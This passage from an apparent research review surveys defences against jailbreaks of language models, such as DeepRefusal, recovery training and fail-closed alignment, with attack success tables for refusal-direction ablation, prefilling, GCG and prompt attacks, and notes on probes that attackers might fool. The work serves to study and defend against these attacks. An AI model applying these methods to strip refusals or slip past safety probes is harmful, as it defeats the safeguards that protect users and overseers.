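At p = 0.5, Q and M are both 1 a quarter of the time, so training removes r̂ from about a quarter of the places where it could appear. The software makes separate draws for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The model has to refuse with the direction missing from layers and parts of the request and reply that vary from batch to batch.

Some of the training data consists of recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. The combined loss is

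L = α · E[−log π(r | x, first k tokens of a harmful answer; r̂ removed at random)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′; r̂ removed at random)]

In the second term, (x′, y′) is an ordinary training pair, such as a harmless request with a helpful answer or a harmful request with an immediate refusal. The weight α is 0.2, as in the original recovery training. The data contained about 6,500 examples, and training took 45 minutes on one GPU.

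Xie and colleagues attacked the defended models in two ways through the refusal direction. One removed the direction computed from the defended model itself, and the other removed the direction computed from the original model. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Original | Recovery examples only | Circuit breakers | LAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
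| Request presented as code | 87.1% | 46.7% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| Prefilling | 86.8% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Removing the model's own direction | 92.5% | 77.7% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 0.2% |
| Removing the original model's direction | 92.5% | 76.6% | 48.0% | 87.5% | 0.4% |

LAT stopped prefilling attacks completely but did almost nothing against ablation of the refusal direction. Circuit breakers looked nearly as strong as DeepRefusal when the attacker ablated the defended model's own refusal direction, but the attack succeeded on 48.0% of requests when it used the original model's direction.

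Qi and colleagues left open whether a recovery-trained model still depends on its refusal direction. The recovery-only column shows that this one did. The recovery-trained Llama-3 that Coalson and Hong tested resisted ablation much better, answering only 2.0% of harmful requests afterward. But it also answered only 26% of XSTest's harmless requests, so it may have resisted the attack by refusing almost anything suspicious.

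DeepRefusal did less well on some other models. On Llama-2-7B, removing the defended model's own refusal direction succeeded 36.9% of the time, while removing the original model's direction never worked. On Mistral-7B, requests presented as code succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5% without a defence. Circuit breakers cut that rate to 15.4%. Xie and colleagues give no results for removing the defended Mistral model's own direction.

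The model also got worse at conversation. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, the lowest of any defence tested on that model, although its MMLU score barely changed and its mathematics score fell by only three points.

### What each part of DeepRefusal contributes

Xie and colleagues retrained Llama-3 with parts of the method missing to find out which parts mattered. Without recovery examples, prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time, but ablating the model's own refusal direction never succeeded. When training included recovery examples but didn't remove the refusal direction (p = 0), prefilling succeeded 3.0% of the time and ablation 77.7%. Dependence on the first few tokens and dependence on one direction are therefore separate weaknesses, at least in this model, and training against one hardly helped with the other.

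GCG, by contrast, succeeded 50% of the time with either part alone and 2% with both, possibly because it exploits both weaknesses.

They also varied p, and measured over-refusal on 200 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench.

| p | Success, own direction removed | Success, original direction removed | GCG success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 76.6% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 56.6% | 34% | 22.0% |
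| 0.3 | 73.5% | 11.1% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 49.5% |

(The 3.3% at p = 0.5 doesn't match the 0.2% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

In the row for p = 0.3, removing the original direction had nearly stopped working, but an attacker who recomputed the direction from the retrained model still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Training had apparently moved refusal to a new direction without making the model less dependent on a single direction. Llama-2 showed a milder version of this pattern even at p = 0.5. Both models would have looked safe in a test that used only the original model's direction.

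Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the share of places with r̂ missing rises from 9% to 25%. At the lower rate, the model may be able to refuse by using r̂ in the places where it survives, or by restoring it in a later layer. Training would then do little to teach the model another way of refusing. Xie and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Raising p further added little protection and made the model refuse far more harmless requests. At p = 1 it refused almost half of them. The 28.5% it refused at p = 0.5 is already a lot, though plain refusal training on the same data led to 39.5%. The DeepRefusal paper gives no figure for the original model. In Coalson and Hong's tests, DeepRefusal reduced the share of XSTest requests that Llama-3 answered from 98% to 70%.

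### Fixed and recomputed directions

Xie and colleagues had first tried updating the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. They found that the updated directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal when added or removed. Against the version of DeepRefusal trained this way, removing its own refusal direction succeeded 75.8% of the time and prefilling succeeded 76.2% of the time. These results seem to contradict ReFAT's, but the two groups ran quite different tests.

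Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT against a weaker attack than the one Xie and colleagues used. They took each layer's own direction and set the component along it to its average value on harmless requests, rather than to zero, because harmless requests in Llama-3 don't sit near zero along that axis. Their attack succeeded on 53.3% of requests against the undefended Llama-3. Xie and colleagues searched the candidates for the most effective direction, removed it everywhere, and succeeded on 92.5%. The two groups also used different requests and judges, but a gap of 39 points suggests that the attack success rate against ReFAT, 10.4%, would have been higher under the stronger attack.

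Recomputing may not be the main problem, either. Another version of DeepRefusal used a different fixed direction for each layer, and removing a single direction from it succeeded 77.4% of the time. ReFAT also removes a different direction at each layer. If the attacker's direction differs from a layer's own, this kind of training leaves part of the attacker's direction in place at that layer, and the model can keep relying on it. Training that removes a single direction across layers matches the attack much more closely.

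It is harder to explain why the version with recomputed directions failed badly against prefilling. The version with per-layer directions let only 0.4% of prefilling attacks through, and the only other version that failed badly was the one without recovery examples. The version with recomputed directions may have followed ReFAT in leaving those examples out, or its unstable directions may have disrupted what the model learned from them. The paper doesn't say which, so this comparison is weak evidence against recomputing directions.

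Other attempts to reproduce ReFAT have had mixed results. Coalson and Hong left it out of their tests because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported scores. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) built their own version on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, recomputing the directions every four steps. They had to remove 9 to 12 directions, one after another, to bring refusal of harmful requests clearly below 30%, compared with 4 for the untouched model. Recomputed directions can therefore provide some protection. But the ReFAT models refused 21% to 24% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the untouched model, and the gain was small against a single direction found by gradient descent. Under that attack, the model trained for one pass refused 60% of harmful requests and the untouched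 model refused 53%.

Fixing the direction has its own drawback, because an attacker can estimate a different one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to both methods in *INSEP*, arguing that such training ties a model's robustness to a particular estimate. Xie and colleagues had tried to rule this out for Llama-3 by removing directions constructed in three other ways, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. But Coalson and Hong found that, on the same base model, DeepRefusal let through 16.0% of harmful requests when they removed the difference in means and 37.5% when they removed a direction found by gradient descent. On Llama-2, where Xie and colleagues had measured 36.9%, Coalson and Hong's figures were 1.0% and 2.5%. The two groups disagree about which model DeepRefusal protects better, and neither tested whether the protection survives fine-tuning.

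## 2025 to 2026: why refusal stays shallow and how it was extended through the reply

DeepRefusal and the recovery training it borrows from both train a model to refuse partway through an answer, but that doesn't explain why such training is needed. Ordinary safety training already includes whole refusals, yet it changes mainly the first few tokens. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers traced this to a weak training signal at later tokens. Others found that models detect harmful text deep into a reply but don't act on it, so extending refusal training to later tokens may be solving the wrong problem.

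### Weaker gradients later in the reply

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, blame the gradient. They define its size at position t of a reply y to a request x as

GradMag(t) = ‖∂ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / ∂θ‖

where θ stands for the weights. They give two reasons why it should shrink as t grows. A later token depends on a longer context, which they think dilutes its gradient. And an early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so the weights behind it receive a push from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

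The evidence for this is limited, because the main text reports KL divergences and token counts, not measured gradients. The argument also isn't specific to refusal. Models learn to write long, coherent answers from the same token-by-token loss, so a late position alone can't prevent learning.

To locate the undertrained positions, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first few positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They take the late tokens as a sign of unfinished training. But the count is highest at the start, where safety training has had the most effect, so they have to explain the early ones differently, as a conflict between old and new preferences. Most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting.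 The comparison also paired the base version of Llama-3.1 with the chat version of Llama-3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

Their interventions are more informative. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its reply, they ran the base model alongside it and lowered the score of each base-favoured token v:

new score(v) = aligned(v) − α · [base(v) − aligned(v)]

The method cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%, while MMLU fell by 1.2 points. The other ability tests mostly had short answers, so they wouldn't reveal whether long answers became garbled. The method can only amplify differences that post-training has already made. If the two models agreed exactly after a harmful opening, the correction would be zero. So a shallowly aligned model seems to keep a slight preference for safe continuations after such an opening, but one too weak to change the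 reply without amplification.

Running two models is expensive, so the group also trained the correction into the weights. The table shows the success of longer prefills.

| | Prefilling, before | Prefilling, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8 | 71.8 |
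| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 72.7 |

Recovery examples did almost as well on Llama-2, the only model on which the group compared the two methods, and prefilling attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time. It is therefore unclear how much focusing on base-favoured tokens adds. The group's benchmarks don't measure over-refusal.

### Refusals that predict their own endings

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead explains shallow refusal by how predictable each token is. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", even a base model can predict much of the rest, so training on those later tokens teaches it very little.

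For the usual loss, −log p, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and the twentieth word 0.99, the gradient has size 0.95 for the first word and 0.01 for the twentieth.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and DPO, starting from a base model. Their main assumption, autoregressive consistency, is that beyond some position the base model gives each next token of the training replies a probability above 1 − ε, in harmful answers as well as refusals. They also assume that a small change in the weights changes the late tokens' scores and probabilities only by a limited amount, that the loss gradient never exceeds some size G, and that the learning rate η is small enough for the number of steps K. Under these assumptions,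 training changes the next-token probabilities at late positions by no more than a chosen tolerance τ.

The proof starts from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. When one token has almost all the probability, changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities. With two tokens, the sensitivity is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In general, the sensitivity is below √(2ε).

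Multiplying this by C, the limit on how fast the scores can change with the weights, shows that the late probabilities can change no faster than C√(2ε). Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient. All positions share the same weights, so an update driven by the early tokens could still change the late probabilities, but the same bound limits that change too.

The last step is to show that the late tokens stay predictable as training goes on. Each update can raise √ε by at most αηG, where α is a constant that depends on the smoothness limits. After K updates,

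√(final ε) ≤ √ε + αKηG ≤ √(ε + τ)

The second inequality limits the learning rate. Suppose ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.03. The square roots in it are then 0.1 and 0.2, so αKηG can be at most 0.1. Under that limit, a late token whose probability starts above 0.99 will end above 0.96.

Real models don't meet the central assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the refusals and harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' recovery data. The probabilities rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off. The researchers argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary prose, which can be worded in many ways, and present this as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. But at ε = 0.5 the bound √(2ε) equals 1, which the softmax never exceeds anyway, so the theorem adds no restriction. It supports only the weaker claim that a late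 token with p = 0.5 gets about half the training signal of a very surprising one. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the first tokens.

Even so, a token's predictability explains the size of its gradient better than its position does. The model assigns low probability to a refusal after a harmful opening, so the refusal's tokens produce a strong gradient wherever they occur. This would explain why recovery training works so well with only 256 examples. A direct test would compare gradients at early and late tokens to which the base model assigns equal probability.

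Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a related argument for training that penalises the harm in a model's own replies. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens. Position t contributes

E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | earlier tokens))]

to the gradient. If the reply has already begun to refuse and every possible next word leaves the expected harm at 0.01, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. More data or longer training won't help, because the objective doesn't reward anything beyond that point. The step from there to late tokens staying close to the base model is less secure, since it treats each position's parameters as separate, and real models share them.

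Young's remedy penalizes the model at every position for failing to start a refusal after a harmful opening. At the optimum, this penalty raises the log-odds of a word that begins a refusal by a fixed amount β. With β = 5, a probability of 1% would become 60%. This gives recovery examples a theoretical justification.

### Training against harmful text anywhere in the reply

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, later parts of a reply are weak points too. Lyu and colleagues tested an attack that requires the same control over the reply as prefilling but places the harmful text inside a refusal. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, so a long, proper refusal offers little protection against what comes after it.

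Their defence, adversarial safety alignment, looks for the worst place to recover from. For each training request it considers 32 positions within a refusal at which harmful text might appear, and scores each one:

score = average log-probability of continuing the harmful text − average log-probability of the likeliest refusal

Training then uses the position with the highest score and teaches the model to return to the refusal. The table shows attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

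| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Models trained to recover from harmful openings also partly recovered from harmful text that appeared later. Training on the worst position closed most of the remaining gap and worked about as well as plain recovery training against ordinary prefilling on the two Llama models. On Gemma it did worse, with 25-token prefills succeeding 13.8% of the time instead of 7.1%. It also cut GCG's success on Llama-2 from 34.5% in the original model to 2.5%, but plain recovery training might have done the same. The main results don't include over-refusal. Lyu and colleagues call the method a first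 implementation, not a finished defence.

### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

A model can recognise harm without refusing, which complicates the assumption above that late positions lack something training has to supply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction made it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of the request. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model may judge a request harmless internally and still refuse it.

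The two directions come from different tokens. Harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow it. *HARC* extended the comparison into the reply by averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. Some jailbreaks had made a request look harmless, but the activations showed harmfulness once the model began to answer. For two of the three attacks, role-play and automated rewriting, the refusal signal also returned strongly, but the model kept answering. The third attack, which presented requests as code, produced a weaker signal along both directions.

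The HARC method trains the two signals to appear together. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, m − harmfulness) + max(0, m − refusal)

where each signal is the cosine between an activation and its direction, and m is the level that both must reach. Training applies this to the request and to the start of the reply. It reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The threat model covers only attackers who write prompts, so the results don't show whether the link survives ablation or fine-tuning.

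### Reading the signal partway through

*Any-Depth Alignment*, by researchers at ByteDance and three universities, provides the strongest evidence that the signal persists deep into a reply. The researchers collected harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens from a deliberately misaligned model and used openings of up to 2,500 tokens as prefills. A model passed if it produced a refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens.

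Few models kept refusing after longer prefills. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut the open models' refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, and the rate approached zero as prefills grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, resisted short prefills well, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Training for depth seemed to have moved the failure further into the reply without removing it.

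The group then tried two methods that use what the model had already learned. Both pause the reply at regular intervals and insert the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. In one, the model then writes up to 20 tokens, and the software stops the reply if they contain a refusal. In the other, a linear probe on the activations at the inserted tokens determines whether to stop the reply. The table shows how often each approach stopped or refused on Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens.

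| | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Asking the model if its reply is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Restarting the turn | 90.8% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Restarting the turn also brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% at 500 tokens. The probe stayed near 100% in every open model tested, including a DeepSeek reasoning model that often didn't refuse when its turn restarted.

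In control tests with other tokens, a probe on the last token of the reply was consistently less accurate, and a line break worked much worse than the formatting tokens. The signal also grew clearer further into the reply. So information about harm builds up in the context, but it is easiest to detect at the tokens where the model has learned to decide whether to refuse.

That weakens the claim that safety itself is deep. Restarting the turn puts the model back at the beginning of a reply, where shallow alignment works. A refusal there shows that the model can still recognise harm after 500 tokens of harmful text, but not that it could refuse at token 501 without the restart. The probe learned from thousands of labelled conversations, so it shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

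The method still looks very good as a defence for hosted models. The probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of replies to XSTest's harmless requests (Gemma refused 14%), and each check took about 25 milliseconds. On Gemma, recovery training lost most of its protection after 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, with refusals at 100 tokens falling from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

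However, some harmful text can reach the user before a check, and the probe needs access to activations. The prompt attacks in the tests target the model's reply and weren't designed to fool the probe. Like other filters, the checks don't protect open-weight models.

### Why the signal doesn't stop a prefilled reply

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) examined models' internal representations during successful prefilling attacks. In four small models, a harm probe at the last token of the request gave average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 to the prompts the models answered under attack, about as high as for those they refused without it. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request without the attack and 3% with it.

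As Kwon emphasises, part of this is true by construction, because the model processes the request before the reply and a prefill can't change how it represents the request. The useful finding is that the representation was strong and still failed to prevent compliance. But under a weaker prefill, where the model refused 41 harmful prompts and complied with 29, the harm score predicted which ones it would refuse somewhat better than chance.

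Kwon then intervened on the reply, over the prefill and the 18 tokens that followed it. Each intervention had a control of equal size.

| Intervention on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Refusals with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the harm direction | 48% | 14% (random directions) |
| Adding the difference between refusing and complying states, early in the reply | 74% | 0% (random direction) |
| Cutting early tokens' attention to the prefill | 24% | 1% (equal attention cut elsewhere) |

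The state difference is the average activation when the model refuses minus the average when it complies. Kwon tested it on prompts not used to compute it. Replacing the whole activation with one from a harmful request restored refusal to 100%, but so did the control, an activation from a harmless request, so any large disruption would have the same effect.

Adding the harm direction over the first half of this short window restored 42% of refusals, as much as adding it over the whole window. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it only to the tokens the model had generated, and not to the prefill, restored at most 3%, so more evidence of harm in the model's own words had almost no effect.

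The attention experiment also worked on a model with no safety training. Cutting early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content in the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model behaved similarly. Prefilling seems to work mostly because models ordinarily tend to continue a text, as Lyu and colleagues proposed, and only slightly because of anything specific to safety.

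Kwon ran the full set of causal tests on two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and counted refusals by matching phrases, though checking the content of the replies gave the same pattern. The harm probe was less reliable than its average of 0.97 on AdvBench requests suggests, since it averaged 0.49 on harmful requests worded differently. The "second half" of the reply began only about eight tokens after the prefill, so the results don't show what happens hundreds of tokens later.

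### Deciding before the reply begins

In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (2026), released in October, Ma, Liu and colleagues accept that the first tokens of a reply determine the rest, and they put a safety decision there. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. The method targets attacks spread over several turns, where each message looks innocent.

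Reinforcement learning trains the decision on the last turn of each conversation. In one version, the model gets a reward of 1 if it writes the correct label ("refuse" for a harmful conversation, "comply" for a harmless one) followed by a reply, and 0 otherwise. Requiring a reply stops the model from getting rewards by writing only "refuse". In the other version, a classifier judges the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

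| | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies, human attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Instructions only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Trained on labels | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Trained with a judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
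| Instructions only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained on labels | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Trained with a judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The "instructions only" rows use the same format and two-label instructions, but no training. Asking Llama to assess the request helped only a little, so whatever it already recognised wasn't enough until training taught it to act on that. The label-trained models also refused more than half of the requests in XSB, which, like XSTest, consists of harmless requests that sound risky. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but that seems to understate it.

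The written decision matters more than the assessment. Without the decision line, the trained Llama did worse against human attackers than the original model. Without the assessment, its safety fell much less, though it refused harmless requests more often. When the researchers forced the decision to "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. Forcing it to "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones stayed much safer, so training had also changed the reply.

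The method did not make the reply robust at every depth. The researchers forced each model to decide to refuse, then supplied the start of a harmful answer. A few tokens of that answer undid most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama's protection lasted longer and weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen3 gained very little. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who writes only the user's messages, and they tested fixed conversations, not attackers who adapt to the defence. The method therefore suits hosted models that don't allow prefilling.

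### Telling the two readings apart

To find out whether recovery training improves a model's recognition of harm or only connects an existing harm signal to refusal, researchers could use a probe to read that signal partway through replies, before and after the training. More prefilling tests alone can't settle this, because the model should refuse more often in either case. If refusals rise sharply but the probe is no more accurate afterwards, including on disguised requests unlike the probe's training examples, recovery training has only connected the existing signal to refusal. If the probe becomes more accurate, the training has improved recognition as well.

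Running the same probe on base models would show where the signal comes from. If the probe were equally accurate there, the signal would reflect a general understanding of text, and safety training would only connect it to refusal.

Researchers could also strengthen the harm signal hundreds of tokens into a reply, without restarting the turn, and compare the effect with random changes of the same size. If the model refused, the connection between the harm signal and refusal would already exist that far into the reply and need only a stronger input. If the model kept writing, it would need training to build the connection. Kwon's results from the first few tokens of the reply suggest the second outcome.

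Finally, researchers should test whether attacks can hide the model's internal signal of harmfulness. If an attacker can make a probe output "harmless" while the model keeps writing usable harmful text, the existing signal is too easy to hide, and the case for deeper training is much stronger.

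## 2026: spreading refusal over several internal directions

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to refuse while one direction is missing. But in DeepRefusal's weaker settings, refusal moved to a new direction, which an attacker could also find and remove. A natural next step is to give the model several directions, each able to cause a refusal without the others. Whether models need this depends on how many directions their refusals already use, which researchers disagree about.

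### One direction or many

Wollschläger and colleagues, who find directions by gradient descent, searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They trained N basis vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, and required every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

to behave like a refusal direction, both when ablated and when added. Such a region is a cone. With two basis vectors it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The group found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone worked much less well as dimensions were added, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

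Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the group ablated one such direction, activations in later layers also had a smaller component along the other. They therefore defined a stricter condition called representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition. Each worked better than random directions, although those found later in the search had lower attack success. On Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each direction added to the ablation, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means.

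Wollschläger and colleagues trained all these directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced by ablating or adding the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looks at different reasons for refusing. The researchers collected 11 sets of prompts. Ten contained prompts that a model should refuse because they asked for help with crimes or hate speech, were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. The eleventh contained harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each set gave its own difference-in-means direction. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

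Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% on prompts the model should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% on harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, it stressed that it isn't human, and with the one from incomplete requests, it gave short expressions of confusion. Differences in refusal rates are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but the researchers saw much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths.

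The directions differed more clearly when ablated. On Gemma, ablating any one of ten of the 11 directions removed at most 4% of refusals from a mixed test set, and ablating the other removed 14.1%. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 81.1%. The low figures for the individual directions are surprising, since Arditi and colleagues had disabled most refusals of harmful requests with a direction computed from harmful requests alone. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a topic or style.

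These findings are compatible, because several signals can respond to different things and still feed into one decision, like smoke detectors in different rooms wired to a single alarm.

### Why several directions need not mean redundancy

Ablating any one direction in a refusal cone is supposed to disable refusal, so the directions would not serve as backups for one another. Suppose a harmful request has a component of 3 along each of two directions, and the model refuses when the sum is above 5. The model refuses at the original sum of 6, but removing either component leaves 3, and it complies. The second direction therefore gives the attacker another way to disable refusal. If the threshold were 2 instead, the model would still refuse after losing either component, and the attacker would have to remove both. Both cases have two directions, so we can't tell whether a model is robust just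 by counting them.

Coalson and Hong call a model "fail-open" if removing one direction makes it comply, and "fail-closed" if it still refuses. The terms come from traditional safety engineering, where a partly broken system should deny access. The chat models they tested were fail-open. Ablating only the difference-in-means direction made four of them answer between 60% and 92% of harmful requests.

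Some defended models also depend on one direction to refuse. Coalson and Hong gave Gemma-2-9B recovery training and then attacked it with FlipAttack, which disguises a request by rearranging its words. The attack succeeded 82.0% of the time, the same rate as on the original model, and reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction during generation cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%.

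### Fail-closed alignment step by step

Coalson and Hong's training method builds up refusal directions in rounds. Each round starts with a search for a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model. The search uses Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method, starting from the difference in means.

The software then combines the new direction with all those from earlier rounds, r₁ to rₖ, and computes a matrix Q. The columns of Q have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and span the same space as the k directions. Removing that whole space from an activation h gives

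h′ = h − QQᵀh

With one direction, this is ordinary direction ablation. With several, using Q avoids an error that can arise from ablating them one at a time. If r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 4, 5), ablating r₁ from h gives (0, 4, 5), and then ablating r₂ gives (−1.92, 1.44, 5). The component along r₁ has come back because the two directions are not orthogonal. Using Q removes h's component in the plane containing both directions, which leaves (0, 0, 5).

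Next comes retraining. On harmful requests x with refusals y, the software removes the space at every layer and token, and the model learns to refuse anyway:

safety loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens; h′ in place of h)

On harmless requests nothing is removed, and the loss keeps the model's next-token probabilities π close to those of the original model, π₀:

utility loss = Σₜ KL(π₀ ‖ π) at token t

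The total loss is the safety loss plus λ times the utility loss, with λ = 1. Since the model can't use the old directions, it has to learn another way to refuse. In the next round, the developer finds that new way and removes it too. After ten rounds, the developer keeps the version that best resisted attacks on 50 separate harmful requests.

When Coalson and Hong removed only the newest direction instead of all the earlier ones, attacks on Gemma-2-2B succeeded five times as often, presumably because the model could return to directions it had used before. They also had each model write its own refusals, and replacing these with refusals and answers from other sources nearly doubled the attack success rate.

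### Results against prompts and prefilling

The table shows average success over six prompt attacks, and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the models answered.

| | No defence | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed | XSTest answered, no defence | XSTest answered, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
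| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest overall average attack success rate, at 1.6%. LAT averaged 2.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and DeepRefusal averaged 3.3%. The advantage was clearest against PAIR, which never succeeded more than 4.0% of the time on a fail-closed model. With each of the other defences, PAIR succeeded at least 17.5% of the time on at least one model. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR ran directly against each defended model, so their prompts weren't just old ones that the models had learned to recognise. The worst result was 21.5%, for FlipAttack on Gemma-2-9B.

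Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, more than models with any other defence. That figure averages XSTest with everyday instructions, which the models nearly always answered. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The training data included 200 other XSTest requests, so over-refusal could be worse on sensitive requests of a different kind.

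An attacker who can try many variations of a request succeeds more often. In a test with up to 7,200 random variations of each request, at least one worked for 14% of requests on the fail-closed Llama-2 and 12% on Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82% without a defence. With DeepRefusal, the rate on Gemma was slightly lower, at 8%.

Fail-closed training protected less well against prefilling. Over five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, it reduced the attack's average success rate only from 49.6% to 21.7%. Prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, even though Llama-3-8B was the most robust of the five against prompt attacks. DeepRefusal left the same model just as vulnerable to prefilling when its training omitted recovery examples, which fail-closed training doesn't use either. Coalson and Hong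 say that some models may need explicit training against prefilling.

### How redundant the new directions are

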